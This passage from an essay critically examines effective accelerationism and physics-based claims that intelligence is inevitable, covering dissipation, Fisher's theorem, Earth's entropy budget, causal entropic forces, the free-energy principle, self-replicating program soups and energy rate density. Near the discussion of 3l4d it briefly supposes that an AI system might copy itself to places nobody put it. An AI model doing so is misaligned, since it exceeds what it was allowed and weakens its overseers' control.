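Evolution takes many generations to adapt a species, but the next step, intelligence, lets an animal adapt within its lifetime by noticing patterns that lead it to resources. People then form "meta-organisms" such as companies and states, which compete with one another. Markets direct resources to the companies and states most useful to civilisation, so Verdon and bayeslord regard capitalism as a form of intelligence too. The process approaches a limit they call the "technocapital singularity". They expect intelligence to move out of biological bodies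 along the way, because most free energy lies beyond the Earth.

Verdon has continued to make this argument. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon* (December 2023), he describes life as "a sort of fire" that seeks out free energy. In a 2026 interview for Manifold, *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, he links progress to the generalised second law, which includes the entropy of black holes, and concludes that progress is inevitable.

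The last step in the argument comes from the British philosopher Nick Land. According to Epoch Magazine, Land's 1994 essay "Meltdown" imagines a technocapital singularity, with markets, machinery and intelligence so closely integrated that capitalism seems to run by itself. Kritik Bakış's *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* quotes the essay's opening lines, which include the phrase "markets learn to manufacture intelligence". A footnote in the *Notes* credits Land with treating capitalism as intelligence, and Verdon told Manifold that he is "Landian" on this point.

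Land's argument relies on positive feedback instead of entropy. In a 2017 essay reposted by Obsolete Capitalism (2017), he describes a circuit in which commerce and industry stimulate each other. Suppose £100 of extra trade leads to £50 of extra industrial output, which leads to £25 of extra trade, and so on. The total approaches £200 and growth stops. If each round instead produced 10% more than the last, growth would continue until energy, workers or customers ran short. Whether growth levels off or keeps accelerating therefore depends on how strong the feedback is. Economists can try to measure that strength, but the Crooks relation provides no information about it.

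### Does dissipation favour intelligence?

Verdon said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that people are far better at producing heat than a rock of similar mass. That is true, but the same mass of burning wood produces heat even faster. A 70-kilogram person gives off about 100 watts, or 2,500 watts if we include an average share of the world's fuel and electricity. Seventy kilograms of firewood burning for two hours gives off about 150,000 watts.

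A defender can reply that the fire goes out, while the person finds more fuel. At 2,500 watts, the person uses about 6,000 times the energy in the firewood over 80 years. This is a good reply, because intelligence helps people find energy that a flame could never reach. But plants and microbes also keep capturing energy, and they do it without brains. They store sunlight as chemical energy at a rate of well over 100 trillion watts, several times humanity's energy use, and have done so at a large scale for much longer than humans have existed.

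Intelligence also helps people save energy. A nine-watt LED gives about as much light as an old 60-watt bulb, and people buy it because it wastes less. Speaking to Manifold, Verdon praises the human brain for running on 20 watts, and guesses that Anthropic's Mythos model needs a cluster drawing about a megawatt. If nature favoured whatever dissipated the most energy, the cluster's higher power use would be an advantage. Yet Extropic aims to make AI that needs less energy.

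AI is using less energy per task but more in total. Enlit reports an analysis by the International Energy Agency (IEA) which found that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Yet data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and those focused on AI used 50% more. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* points to more users and more energy-intensive uses. Total dissipation therefore rose, as e/acc would predict, but only because demand grew faster than efficiency.

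The chain of argument also changes its measure of success. It starts with capturing free energy and converting it to entropy, but by the end the *Notes* describe converting free energy to "utility". The two can differ considerably. Charging a battery captures free energy and keeps most of it from becoming heat, while a short circuit turns it all into heat and does nothing useful. By 2026 Verdon was emphasising persistence, meaning how long a system maintains itself. A diamond persists for a billion years without capturing anything, so persistence doesn't require intelligence either.

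The claims about consciousness have even less support. Verdon and bayeslord suggest that consciousness appears once intelligence is great enough, and that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would be at a thermodynamic disadvantage. If a conscious machine and an unconscious one were equally easy to reach and released the same heat, England's formula would give neither an advantage.

### Markets and Fisher's theorem

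England's formula applies to a system with definite microscopic states, surroundings at a known temperature and an outside drive. A company obeys the laws of physics, but its success has no fixed relation to the heat it releases. A law firm and an aluminium smelter may make the same profit while using very different amounts of electricity, and if power becomes expensive, the smelter is likely to close first. Predicting which firm will grow requires knowledge of prices, customers and laws.

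The *Notes* base their argument about markets on a different result, Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. Verdon and bayeslord take it to mean that average fitness changes in proportion to the variance in fitness. They infer that central control, which tends to suppress variance, makes a civilisation less adaptable.

A simple version of the theorem is easy to derive. Let a fraction pᵢ of a population belong to type i, which grows at rate fᵢ, and let f̄ be the average growth rate. A type's share rises if it grows faster than average, so

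dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(fᵢ − f̄).

Multiplying by fᵢ and adding up all the types gives

df̄/dt = Σpᵢfᵢ² − f̄²,

which is the variance of the growth rates. If half the population grows at 1% a year and half at 3%, the average is 2% and initially rises by 0.01 percentage points a year.

The result holds only if growth rates stay fixed and offspring inherit them. Ronald Fisher's own theorem, published in 1930, covers the part of the change in fitness that comes from selection on heritable differences. Average fitness can still fall overall if the environment worsens.

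Selection also uses up variance. In the example, the faster type takes over until nearly everyone grows at 3%, and then improvement stops. New variants can restart it, which supports the point that experiments are valuable. But adding variance can also lower average growth. If a tenth of the population switched to a type that shrinks by 10% a year, the variance would rise almost fourteenfold and the average growth rate would drop from 2% to 0.8%. Much of the improvement that followed would come from the shrinking type dying out.

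The theorem therefore can't show that markets should be free of regulation. An unregulated monopoly may reduce variance, and an antitrust authority may increase it by breaking the monopoly up. Fitness in Fisher's sense also means only success in leaving descendants, which need not bring intelligence, free-energy capture or human welfare.

### An entropy budget for the Earth

Intelligent life has so far made only a tiny difference to how much entropy the Earth produces. One might expect a noticeable difference if the universe favoured intelligence for dissipating energy.

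The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. Dividing by the Sun's surface temperature, 5,800 kelvin, gives the entropy that arrives, about 0.2 × 10¹⁴ joules per kelvin each second. The Earth sends the same energy back into space at about 255 kelvin, and this radiation carries away about 4.7 × 10¹⁴. The difference, 4.5 × 10¹⁴ joules per kelvin per second, is the entropy that the Earth produces. (Radiation actually carries a third more entropy than this simple division gives, but the comparisons below hardly change.)

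Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, nearly all of which ends up as heat at around 293 kelvin. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports IEA estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 and will use 950 in 2030, or an average of 55 billion and 108 billion watts.

| Source | Power (watts) | Entropy produced (J/K per second) | Share of the Earth's total |
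|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight absorbed and re-emitted | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ | 100% |
| All human energy use | 2 × 10¹³ | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 0.015% |
| Data centres, 2025 | 5.5 × 10¹⁰ | 1.9 × 10⁸ | 0.00004% |
| Data centres, 2030 (projected) | 1.1 × 10¹¹ | 3.7 × 10⁸ | 0.00008% |

Data centres account for a much larger share of electricity demand. The IEA puts them at 1.5% of world demand in 2025. Changemakr Asia's *Global electricity demand set to accelerate through 2027* reports an IEA total of 28,600 terawatt-hours, which would make the share 1.7%.

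One critic of e/acc goes further and argues that life as a whole leaves the Earth's entropy production unchanged. A tree growing on dark soil turns some sunlight into sugar, which it later burns, and the rest of the light warms the leaves and the ground. Without the tree, the soil would absorb the light and release the same energy as heat. The critic makes the same point about Mercury, a lifeless planet that receives roughly as much sunlight in total as the Earth because it is much smaller but much closer to the Sun.

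This usefully corrects the idea that sunlight needs life to dissipate, but it overlooks reflectivity. The Earth reflects about 30% of the sunlight that reaches it, and living things affect that share. Forests darken the land, while some plankton release gases that help form bright clouds. If the Earth reflected 29% instead of 30%, it would absorb another 1.7 × 10¹⁵ watts, more than eighty times what humanity uses. Life could therefore change the Earth's entropy production considerably without machines.

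Life can raise or lower the Earth's entropy production. Some geologists think that the first microbes to release large amounts of oxygen destroyed much of the atmosphere's methane, a greenhouse gas, and so helped cause a global ice age more than two billion years ago. If the ice-covered Earth reflected 60% of the sunlight, its entropy production would have been about a third lower than today's.

A lifeless planet can also produce more entropy than a living one. If the Earth were perfectly black and spread its heat as evenly as it does now, it would produce about 30% more entropy. The comparison with Mercury also needs correcting. Mercury is hotter than the Earth, so each joule it radiates carries away less entropy, and its total entropy production is perhaps 60% of the Earth's. But this difference comes from Mercury's closeness to the Sun and slow rotation, so it isn't evidence that life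 increases dissipation.

### The universe as a whole

The *Notes* speak of what "the universe" favours, but England's formula applies only to a driven system whose surroundings absorb heat. The Earth is such a system, because sunlight drives it and it loses heat to cold space. As far as anyone knows, nothing outside the universe drives it or absorbs its heat. The ordinary second law still applies to the universe, but it allows the universe to run down without ever producing intelligence.

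A defender could apply the formula to each planet separately. The likelihood of intelligence would then depend on each planet's chemistry and on the barriers between states, both of which the formula takes as given. It would not follow that the universe has a general preference for intelligence.

If the universe did favour entropy, black holes would be much better at producing it than minds are. *A Larger Estimate of the Entropy of the Universe* (Egan and Lineweaver, 2009) estimates how much entropy different objects contain. The table gives its figures, in units of Boltzmann's constant k, for the region inside the cosmic event horizon. Light leaving now from beyond this horizon, about 15.7 billion light years away, will never reach us.

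| Component | Entropy (k) |
|---|---|
| The cosmic event horizon itself | 2.6 × 10¹²² |
| Supermassive black holes | 1.2 × 10¹⁰³ |
| Black holes left by stars | 2.2 × 10⁹⁶ |
| Photons | 2.0 × 10⁸⁸ |
| Neutrinos left from the early universe | 1.9 × 10⁸⁸ |
| Dark matter | 6 × 10⁸⁶ |
| Gravitons left from the early universe | 2.3 × 10⁸⁶ |
| Gas between stars and galaxies | 2.7 × 10⁸⁰ |
| Stars | 3.5 × 10⁷⁸ |

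Several of these figures are uncertain. Egan and Lineweaver warn that the horizon's entropy may greatly overstate what the region contains, and they leave out medium-sized black holes whose existence is speculative. They include gravitational entropy only for black holes and gravitons, because nobody knows how to calculate it in general. But even without the horizon, supermassive black holes have more than a hundred trillion times the combined entropy of everything listed below the black holes in the table.

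The table shows how much entropy exists now, whereas e/acc concerns how fast entropy grows. Black holes rank highest on that measure too. A black hole's entropy is proportional to the square of its mass, so adding a kilogram to one of ten solar masses produces about 10⁴⁸ units of entropy. At its present rate of energy use, humanity would take almost seven million years to produce as much. Even a civilisation that converted the whole kilogram into heat at the temperature of deep space would produce less than a 400-millionth as much.

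The critic of e/acc adds an example in which intelligence lowers entropy production. When two black holes of three solar masses merge, their total entropy nearly doubles. If a civilisation running on all the starlight in the Milky Way stopped such a merger to protect an inhabited system, it would prevent more entropy than its energy use produces in a hundred billion years.

One answer is that life may still be the best dissipator available locally. The Earth cannot fall into a black hole because none is near enough, and it has no easy way to become one. The same kind of barrier keeps diamond from becoming graphite. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the prediction depend on local conditions, so the prediction no longer describes a tendency of the whole universe.

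### Energy that would otherwise stay locked up

The best defence of e/acc is that a growing civilisation could release energy that nothing else would. Verdon told Manifold that the universe holds great rewards behind "a barrier of complexity", which AI could help people cross.

The oceans, for example, hold about 4.6 × 10¹⁶ kilograms of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Fusing all of it would release roughly 1.6 × 10³¹ joules, as much energy as the Earth absorbs from the Sun in four million years. Deuterium nuclei repel one another strongly, and no natural process on Earth fuses more than a negligible number of them. If people built fusion reactors that could use deuterium, they would release free energy that might otherwise stay in the oceans for as long as the oceans exist.

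Sunlight offers even more. The Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, and much of the rest travels through space unabsorbed. Verdon hopes people will build a Dyson swarm, a vast number of satellites that together capture a star's light. A swarm that caught all the sunlight and re-emitted it at 255 kelvin would produce about three billion times as much entropy as the Earth does now.

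These figures answer the objection that intelligent life is too small to matter, at least within the solar system. Its small share today is no evidence that the share must stay small. But a thick cloud of dust around a star also absorbs the star's light and re-emits it as infrared, and such clouds form without intelligence. The swarm could do something useful with the light first, but an entropy budget doesn't measure that advantage.

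The defence also needs much more than physics. Intelligent life would have to evolve, survive its own weapons and accidents, master the technology and keep wanting more energy. If energy use grew by 2% a year, in about 440 years it would equal all the sunlight the Earth absorbs, and the waste heat would make the planet far too hot. People or machines would then have to choose whether to stop this growth or move it into space.

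The heat that a Dyson swarm might release also doesn't explain why anyone would build one. Unused sunlight, like buried coal, is a resource that intelligent beings can use once they exist, but it doesn't produce them.

### Following the "will of the universe"

Verdon and bayeslord also draw a moral conclusion. In the *Notes* they write that e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe" by leaning into its thermodynamic bias. *Reason* quotes a more dramatic version from Verdon's X account: "We're building the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us."

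Even if the physical claim were true, it would show only that some futures are more probable than others, not that people should help to bring them about. The philosopher David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that arguments that move from what is the case to what ought to be the case need to justify that step. The missing premise here is that people ought to promote whatever physics makes likely, which few would accept in general. A comment under the *Notes* imagines a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills her nutrients to return to the soil. By the same premise, people ought to hasten the death of every star, since the second law predicts that outcome more clearly than it predicts AI.

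On Manifold, Verdon made a more careful argument. He regards pleasure and pain as rough signals of whether an organism is likely to survive and pass on its genes or ideas. He therefore thinks that trying to maximise pleasure risks pursuing a faulty signal, as people do with addictive apps. He would rather pursue survival directly and measure progress by how much free energy a civilisation captures, which he considers more objective than human feelings.

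Energy capture is easier to measure than happiness, but so is mass, and that gives nobody a duty to make things heavier. Pain may have evolved because it helped animals survive, yet it can matter for its own sake. Most people think a dying patient should have morphine, even though it doesn't improve anyone's chance of survival. Verdon also lists longer lives, better health and less suffering among the benefits of AI. These are good reasons to want some kinds of AI, and they don't depend on any connection with entropy.

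The other difficulty is that a law of nature holds whether or not a movement supports it. Verdon told Manifold that people "don't actually have the power to stop progress". But in the same interview he described a future in which opponents of AI set up a world government, stifle progress and leave humanity unable to deflect an asteroid. If that could happen, AI progress is preventable. He also said that the world is far more steerable than people think, and that believing in a future makes it more likely. If so, people who want to slow AI down can also make their preferred future more likely by believing in it.

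Verdon could answer that the outcome is certain and the movement only brings it sooner. This fits the aim he and bayeslord state in the *Notes*, which is to help the process accelerate. But if supporters can hasten the outcome, opponents may be able to delay it, perhaps by centuries, and an asteroid or a war could prevent it in the meantime. With his slogan "accelerate or die", Verdon gives a different reason to expect opponents to fail, which is that faster-moving rivals will outcompete them. That argument depends on competition and would be just as strong if dissipation favoured no particular outcome.

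## Theories that derive intelligence from self-organisation

England's formula has no term for intelligence, so effective accelerationists have to add it later. Other researchers try to derive foresight, prediction or something like belief directly from the way a physical system moves, or they look for life in code that rearranges itself.

### Causal entropic forces

A stretched rubber band pulls back mainly because its long molecules have far more ways to be tangled than to be straight. Physicists call this an entropic force and write it as F = T∇S, the temperature multiplied by how steeply entropy rises in each direction. The physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross and the mathematician Cameron Freer proposed a version that counts futures instead of present arrangements. For any state a system might be in now, Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, consider every path it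 could take over a period τ, and define the entropy of those paths as

S_c = −k Σ P(path) ln P(path).

Causal path entropy, S_c, is high when many different futures are about equally likely. The causal entropic force is F = T_c∇S_c, where T_c is a constant that sets its strength.

Suppose a particle sits on a row of five squares and moves one square left or right at random every second, except that at either end it can only move inwards. Over two seconds, the path entropy is 0.69k from an end square, 1.04k from the next square and 1.39k from the middle. The force therefore pushes the particle towards the middle.

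In Wissner-Gross and Freer's simulations, the force drove a particle to the centre of a box. Applied to a cart with a hanging pole, it made the cart swing the pole up and balance it. A disk too large to enter a tube knocked a smaller disk into the tube, which freed a third disk stuck inside. Two disks in separate compartments brought an object within reach by pulling both ends of a string at the same time. Nobody had programmed these goals, but the force had to be strong enough to overcome the system's own dynamics, and τ had to be longer than, for example, the time the pole takes to swing.

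In Inside Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* (2013), Wissner-Gross calls the result "a grand unified theory of intelligence". In io9's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics*, he suggests that superintelligence may emerge from the effort to take control of all possible futures.

No such force acts on real matter. A rubber band can pull without any calculation because its molecules constantly jostle through their possible arrangements, but a particle in a box doesn't go through its possible futures before it moves. In a New Yorker essay, *A Grand Unified Theory of Everything*, Marcus and Davis (2013) pointed out that gas particles don't gather in the middle of their container and that no physical law lets an unaided cart balance a pole. The science writer Philip Ball (2013) likewise saw "no real reason" for the particles to obey the force, which the researchers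 had imposed. He still thought the work worthwhile, and in *Stuck in the middle again* he defended asking how a system would behave under invented laws.

A more recent simulation shows that the foresight comes from the steering algorithm. *Emergence of Physical Intelligence via Controllable Information Production* (2026) describes a ball in a box, steered by an algorithm that looks ahead and maximises a related quantity. The ball keeps away from the walls, whereas with random steering its positions spread evenly through the box.

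The behaviour also depends on which futures one counts. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) describes a cart that maximises the variety of its future actions and states. Its pole keeps swinging from side to side instead of settling upright.

The physicist Hilbert Kappen raised a mathematical objection in *Comment: Causal entropic forces* (2013). If the random kicks a system receives are equally strong everywhere, each moment adds the same amount of entropy to its paths wherever it started. The path entropy is then the same for every state, and the force is zero, even if walls reflect the particle. In the row of squares, if a particle at the end can bounce off the wall and stay where it is, every square offers two equally likely moves. The path entropy is then 1.39k everywhere, and nothing pushes the particle to the middle. Kappen allows that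 hidden variables might explain the results for the tool and cooperation puzzles, but not those for the particle in the box or the pole.

Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that real agents could come to behave this way by learning a model of their world and using it to sample possible futures, and that natural selection might favour agents that did. This is plausible, since keeping options open is often useful. But an agent that can learn and use such a model is already fairly intelligent, and evolution or an engineer has to produce it. The theory also has exceptions as a description of intelligent behaviour. Marcus and Davis note that an ape offered a grape and a piece of cucumber takes the grape instead of waiting to preserve its options, and that people get married even though this narrows theirs.

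In a more recent essay, *How to Compress AI Timelines*, Wissner-Gross still presents intelligence as a physical force. But he also calls the Singularity "something we can schedule" and urges AI researchers to get to work on it, which makes its arrival depend on their decisions.

### The cost of useless memory

A second result is much more secure. Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, considered a system that responds to a changing signal, such as a molecule that changes shape with the amount of sugar around it. The molecule's shape carries information about the present sugar level, which they call memory, I_mem. Some of this is also information about the next sugar level, I_pred. They proved that the average work dissipated as the signal changes is

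W = kT(I_mem − I_pred).

The difference in brackets is memory that doesn't help to predict anything, or "nostalgia" in their terms.

Suppose the signal is either high or low and the system copies it perfectly. Its memory then holds one bit, or 0.69 in the natural units of the formula. If the signal never changes, the copy predicts the next value perfectly and the system loses no energy. If the signal flips one time in ten, the loss is about 0.33 kT per step. If each new value is a coin toss, the memory predicts nothing and the loss is 0.69 kT, which is Landauer's minimum for erasing a bit. These figures are minimums because a system can lose more energy as it settles after each change. In *Energy Dissipation and Information Flow in Coupled Markovian Systems*, Quenneville and Sivak (2018) found that in simple models nostalgia accounts for all the dissipation when the signal changes very slowly.

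In a sense this is a physical reward for prediction, but a system can also minimise its loss by remembering nothing. A pebble that doesn't respond to sugar has no memory, no predictive information and no loss. Still and colleagues therefore conclude only that a system must be predictive if it is "constructed to keep memory" *and* runs as efficiently as possible. Something else has to make memory worth having. For a bacterium, that is natural selection, because a bacterium that can sense sugar eats more.

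The energy saved is also small. Splitting one molecule of ATP releases roughly thirty times the minimum energy lost per useless bit. A human brain would have to waste about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second for this minimum to account for its twenty watts. Brains make up for the energy they use by helping animals find food and avoid danger, but the formula leaves out these benefits. It assumes that the system has no effect on the signal, whereas an animal that walks towards food changes what it will sense next.

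The result offers only awkward support for the thermodynamic argument, because it favours systems that dissipate *less*. *On the thermodynamics of prediction under dissipative adaptation* (2020) tries to combine the two ideas, so that matter would come to both absorb a lot of work and predict its surroundings. It still requires competing outcomes to have similar energy and similar kinetic accessibility, a condition that was already the weak point of dissipative adaptation.

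### The free-energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle is the most ambitious attempt to find something like thought in physics. It holds that any system that lasts and has a suitable boundary can be described as if it were inferring the causes of its inputs. Friston set out a version for physical systems in general in *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019).

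The free energy here measures information, not the capacity to do work. It is

F = D − ln p(s),

where p(s) is how probable the input s is according to a model of the world, and D measures how far a belief about the causes of s is from the best belief one could form. Suppose that sugar is near a bacterium half the time, and that its sensor fires 80% of the time when sugar is near and 20% of the time when it isn't. When the sensor fires, the probability that sugar is near is 80%. If the bacterium's internal state corresponds to that belief, D is zero and F is 0.69. If it corresponds to a belief of 50%, F is 0.92. A system can lower F by improving its beliefs, or by acting so that it receives less surprising inputs.

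The boundary is called a Markov blanket. As *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?* (2020) explains, the states inside are independent of the states outside once the state of the blanket is known:

p(inside, outside | blanket) = p(inside | blanket) × p(outside | blanket).

The Markov blanket of a house might be its doors and windows. Weather affects the living room only through them, so someone who knew exactly what was happening at every door and window would learn nothing more about the room by checking the weather. The usual example is a cell's membrane. Friston divides the blanket into sensory states, through which the world affects the system, and active states, through which the system affects the world.

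In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) tested these assumptions on linear systems with random noise and weak connections, which are among the simplest that could satisfy them. The assumptions held only in a very narrow range of cases. One reason is that a physical boundary need not be a statistical one, because its present state may not record past events that affected both sides. If rain blew in through a window an hour ago and someone has since shut and dried it, the wet carpet is still evidence of puddles outside, since the same rain caused both. The cases that did qualify also needed a symmetry between sensing and acting that living things rarely have.

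They also questioned how informative the principle is where it does apply. Its mathematics describes the average change over many possible histories that share the same blanket state, but what one system does next depends on its own history, which this average leaves out. They compared it to being told that organisms in a population maximise their number of descendants on average, which helps little in predicting what one of them will do.

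Friston and his co-authors replied in *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022). They accept that Markov blankets are rare in small, simple systems but argue that the blankets become common as systems get larger, so that "essentially all physical systems feature Markov blankets". They also grant that the principle applies "vacuously" to some systems, including linear ones like those Aguilera and colleagues studied, and reveals nothing interesting about them.

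This reply makes the principle more general, but it also means the principle can't be used to predict intelligence. The Sun warms the inside of a stone only through its surface. The temperature in the middle follows the average temperature outside, so one could describe the stone as estimating the weather. If the stone qualifies, satisfying the principle is no sign that a system thinks or ever will. Supporters can reply that stones and brains have different kinds of blanket, and *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) does classify objects by how their blankets behave over time. That may be a useful way to describe existing objects, but the principle takes the object and its blanket as given, and assigns no probability to matter forming a brain instead of a stone. The principle applies to brains without implying that they were inevitable, just as Newton's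 laws apply to rockets without implying that rockets were.

The philosophical objection is that a system can be modelled as if it makes inferences without literally making them. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) distinguish between using Markov blankets to simplify a model of a system and claiming that the system itself has such a boundary and performs inference. They argue that the second claim needs philosophical premises that the mathematics doesn't supply. A forecaster can use a model to infer where a storm will go, for example, but this doesn't mean that the storm is forecasting. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, reply that there is a continuum between the two uses. Even if a stone literally made inferences, though, it would not be developing towards general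 intelligence.

### Self-replicating programs from random code

Inference and foresight both need a system that something else has already organised. In biology, heredity made this organisation possible, so it matters how easily heredity can begin. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) found in *Computational Life* that heredity can begin by itself in a computer.

The researchers filled a "primordial soup" with 131,072 programs, each a random string of 64 bytes. The programming language has ten instructions, which move two pointers, add or subtract one, copy a byte from one pointer to the other, or start and end a loop. The other 246 possible byte values do nothing when run, so a typical random program contains only two or three instructions. In each round, or epoch, the computer joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as one program and then split it in two again, without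 rewarding any particular result. The code and the data were the same bytes, so a program could overwrite itself or its partner.

In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-replicating programs took over the soup within 16,000 epochs. A program that copies itself over its partner turns one copy into two, then four, so a takeover is fast once it starts. The researchers detected takeovers by compressing the whole soup, since many copies of the same string compress well.

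Their controls addressed the suspicion that chance alone had written the replicators:

- Without any random mutation, takeovers were about as common. With the pairings fixed in advance as well, they occurred in roughly half the runs.
- When runs lasted only 128 epochs, 3 in 1,000 had a takeover, so few soups contained a successful replicator from the start.
- When the researchers planted one working replicator in the soup, it took over within 128 epochs only 22% of the time. Many replicators must therefore die out unnoticed.

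They concluded that replicators arose mainly because programs modified themselves and one another. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team at Google, has since undermined this conclusion. The team built a detector that recognises a replicator when it first appears, whether or not it spreads. They then compared the soup with simpler methods that generate or alter programs at random without letting them interact.

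| Method | Programs tested, on average, per replicator found |
|---|---|
| Interacting programs in the soup | 5 million |
| New random programs, all byte values equally likely | 29 million |
| New random programs, half the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |
| Random changes to 1% of bytes, all values equally likely | 440 million |
| Random changes to 1% of bytes, using the mix with 64 | 990,000 |

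Interaction between programs is better than a blind search at producing a replicator, but worse than a random search with a well-chosen mix of bytes. The byte value 64 helps because it can place the two pointers exactly one program apart. Interaction is still essential once a replicator exists, because replicators can spread only by overwriting other programs.

Knierim and colleagues also tested whether replicators must be assembled from smaller pieces that the soup has already copied. When they blocked most such mergers, replicators still appeared but no longer took over. This result is relevant to Agüera y Arcas's book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), which uses the soup experiments to argue that life is a form of computation and grows more complex as replicators merge. In the soup, at least, the first replicators can appear without merging.

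How easily replicators appear depends heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth where a single byte can copy itself, replicators took over in nearly every run within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw no takeovers, even after billions of executions. The shortest replicator they could write was 60 bytes long in SUBLEQ and 25 bytes in a modified version of the language. There are about 10⁶⁰ strings of 25 bytes, so unless a great many of them work, one will not arise by chance. Yet replicators that the researchers planted in these soups often took over.

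### From replicators to general intelligence

The soup is good evidence that heredity can start without a designer, which removes one objection to the idea that matter can organise itself into something that evolves. It is much weaker evidence that the process leads to intelligence, because a medium's capacity to hold intelligence is little evidence that intelligence will arise in it. SUBLEQ can express any program that an ordinary computer can run, including an AI system, yet its soup stayed random.

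Evolution continued after the first replicators appeared. In a soup that ran the instructions of the Z80, a processor from the 1970s, early replicators copied themselves by a roundabout method, and later ones displaced them by using the chip's built-in commands for copying memory. These changes only improved copying. Programs in the main experiment can't grow beyond 64 bytes, and the whole soup holds about eight megabytes. It contains nothing to understand except other short programs, so a more intelligent program would have little to gain. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) adds that the interpreter that runs the code is fixed, so evolution can't change the rules of interaction. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues list as an open question how much complexity such systems can produce.

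A larger and richer soup might go further, and nothing in physics forbids it from eventually producing general intelligence. But people would have to choose the language, build the computers and pay for the electricity, so they would still be building AI, though in an unusual way.

3l4d expects a superintelligence to form by itself in the information people have accumulated. The internet is a poor place for this to happen. In the soup, every byte is potentially an instruction, every program gets a turn to run, and any program may overwrite its neighbour. Most data on the internet is video, pictures and text that no processor runs as code. Operating systems stop programs from writing to one another's memory, and storage systems correct stray changes. Useful programs on real machines are also long, which makes them closer to SUBLEQ programs than to Forth ones. People wrote the self-replicating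 programs that have spread across the internet since the Morris worm of 1988.

3l4d is right that language models get much of their ability from text that people wrote for other purposes, and that ability has often surprised the engineers who trained them. But the text sat on servers for years without becoming a model. To turn it into one, companies had to gather it, choose a training method and run many thousands of chips for weeks or months. An AI system might acquire abilities nobody intended, or copy itself to places where nobody put it. That would be a good reason to watch such systems closely, but somebody would still have had to decide to train the system in the first place.

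## Claimed laws of increasing complexity

3l4d's essay gives no mechanism that would turn stored information into a superintelligence. 3l4d points to the long progression from particles to people and infers that something more complex should come next. The argument could work without a mechanism if there were a law of nature that complexity increases.

Several scientists have proposed a law of increasing complexity, or something close to one. Each has to choose a quantity to measure, because "complexity" has no agreed definition. The physicist Seth Lloyd has collected more than forty ways of measuring it (Solis 2023, *Reexamining "Free Energy Rate Density" as a Complexity Metric*).

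### Energy rate density

The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson uses energy rate density, the power flowing through a system divided by its mass, to measure complexity. The Sun emits 4 × 10²⁶ watts and has a mass of 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms, which gives 0.0002 watts per kilogram. An adult of 65 kilograms who eats 2,800 kilocalories a day uses about 136 watts, or 2 watts per kilogram.

Chaisson (2015), in *Energy Flows in Low-entropy Complex Systems*, finds that this quantity has generally risen at an increasing rate over 14 billion years. The table combines his figures with those from two of his earlier papers, *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* (2014) and *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities* (2012).

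| System | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Milky Way | 0.00001 |
| Sun | 0.0002 |
| Reptiles | 0.3 |
| The most productive plants | 1 |
| Human body | 2 |
| Birds | 9 |
| Human brain | 15 |
| Laptop computer | 28 |
| Human society | 50 |
| Jet airliner | 2,700 |

Chaisson sees no purpose in this rise and says that evolution "is not a predictive science". Yet in the 2012 paper he writes that new forms of complexity will inevitably replace humanity as the most complex system known, and that people "should not and could not" halt the growth of machines.

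The ranking is flawed because it puts a hair dryer above both a brain and an AI chip. A hair dryer that draws 1,500 watts and weighs half a kilogram has an energy rate density of 3,000 watts per kilogram. A brain that uses 20 watts and weighs 1.4 kilograms has about 14, roughly 200 times less. An Nvidia H100, a chip used for AI, draws up to 350 watts on a circuit card of about 1.2 kilograms. That is about 290 watts per kilogram, which is more than the brain but only a tenth as much as the hair dryer.

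The result also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. The H100's silicon weighs a gram or two, so counting the silicon without the card would give about 200,000 watts per kilogram. Solis reports that Chaisson's 2001 book gave a Pentium II chip 10 million watts per kilogram and called such chips more complex than brains, though not more sentient. For society, Chaisson divides the world's energy use by the mass of people alone, although most of that energy goes through machines and buildings. Including everything people have built, roughly 1.1 trillion tonnes, lowers society's figure from 50 watts per kilogram to about 0.02, which is less than that of an average plant.

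Living things do not follow the ranking well either. Solis takes figures from Chaisson's own book of 100 watts per kilogram for the gut bacterium *E. coli* and 1,000 for the soil bacterium *Azotobacter*, against about 10 for a person riding a bicycle. Bacteria are also much older than animals, so if early ones used energy this fast while growing, the curve for life would have peaked billions of years ago. Chaisson replies that he expects exceptions and claims only a general trend. But he rejects genome size as a measure of complexity because a lungfish has about forty times as much DNA as a human, and by that standard the bacteria should count against energy rate density.

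Solis's most serious objection is that the argument is circular. Without an independent measure of complexity, nothing could show that energy rate density fails to track it. For example, Chaisson once wrote that galaxies were as complex as a tropical forest, but he now cites their low energy rate density as a sign that they are simple.

Energy rate density is a real physical quantity, and gram for gram, a brain uses energy about 75,000 times as fast as the Sun. But a chip ranks high because a lot of power passes through a small object, as in a heating element. A chip that did the same work with half the power would rank lower.

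### Functional information

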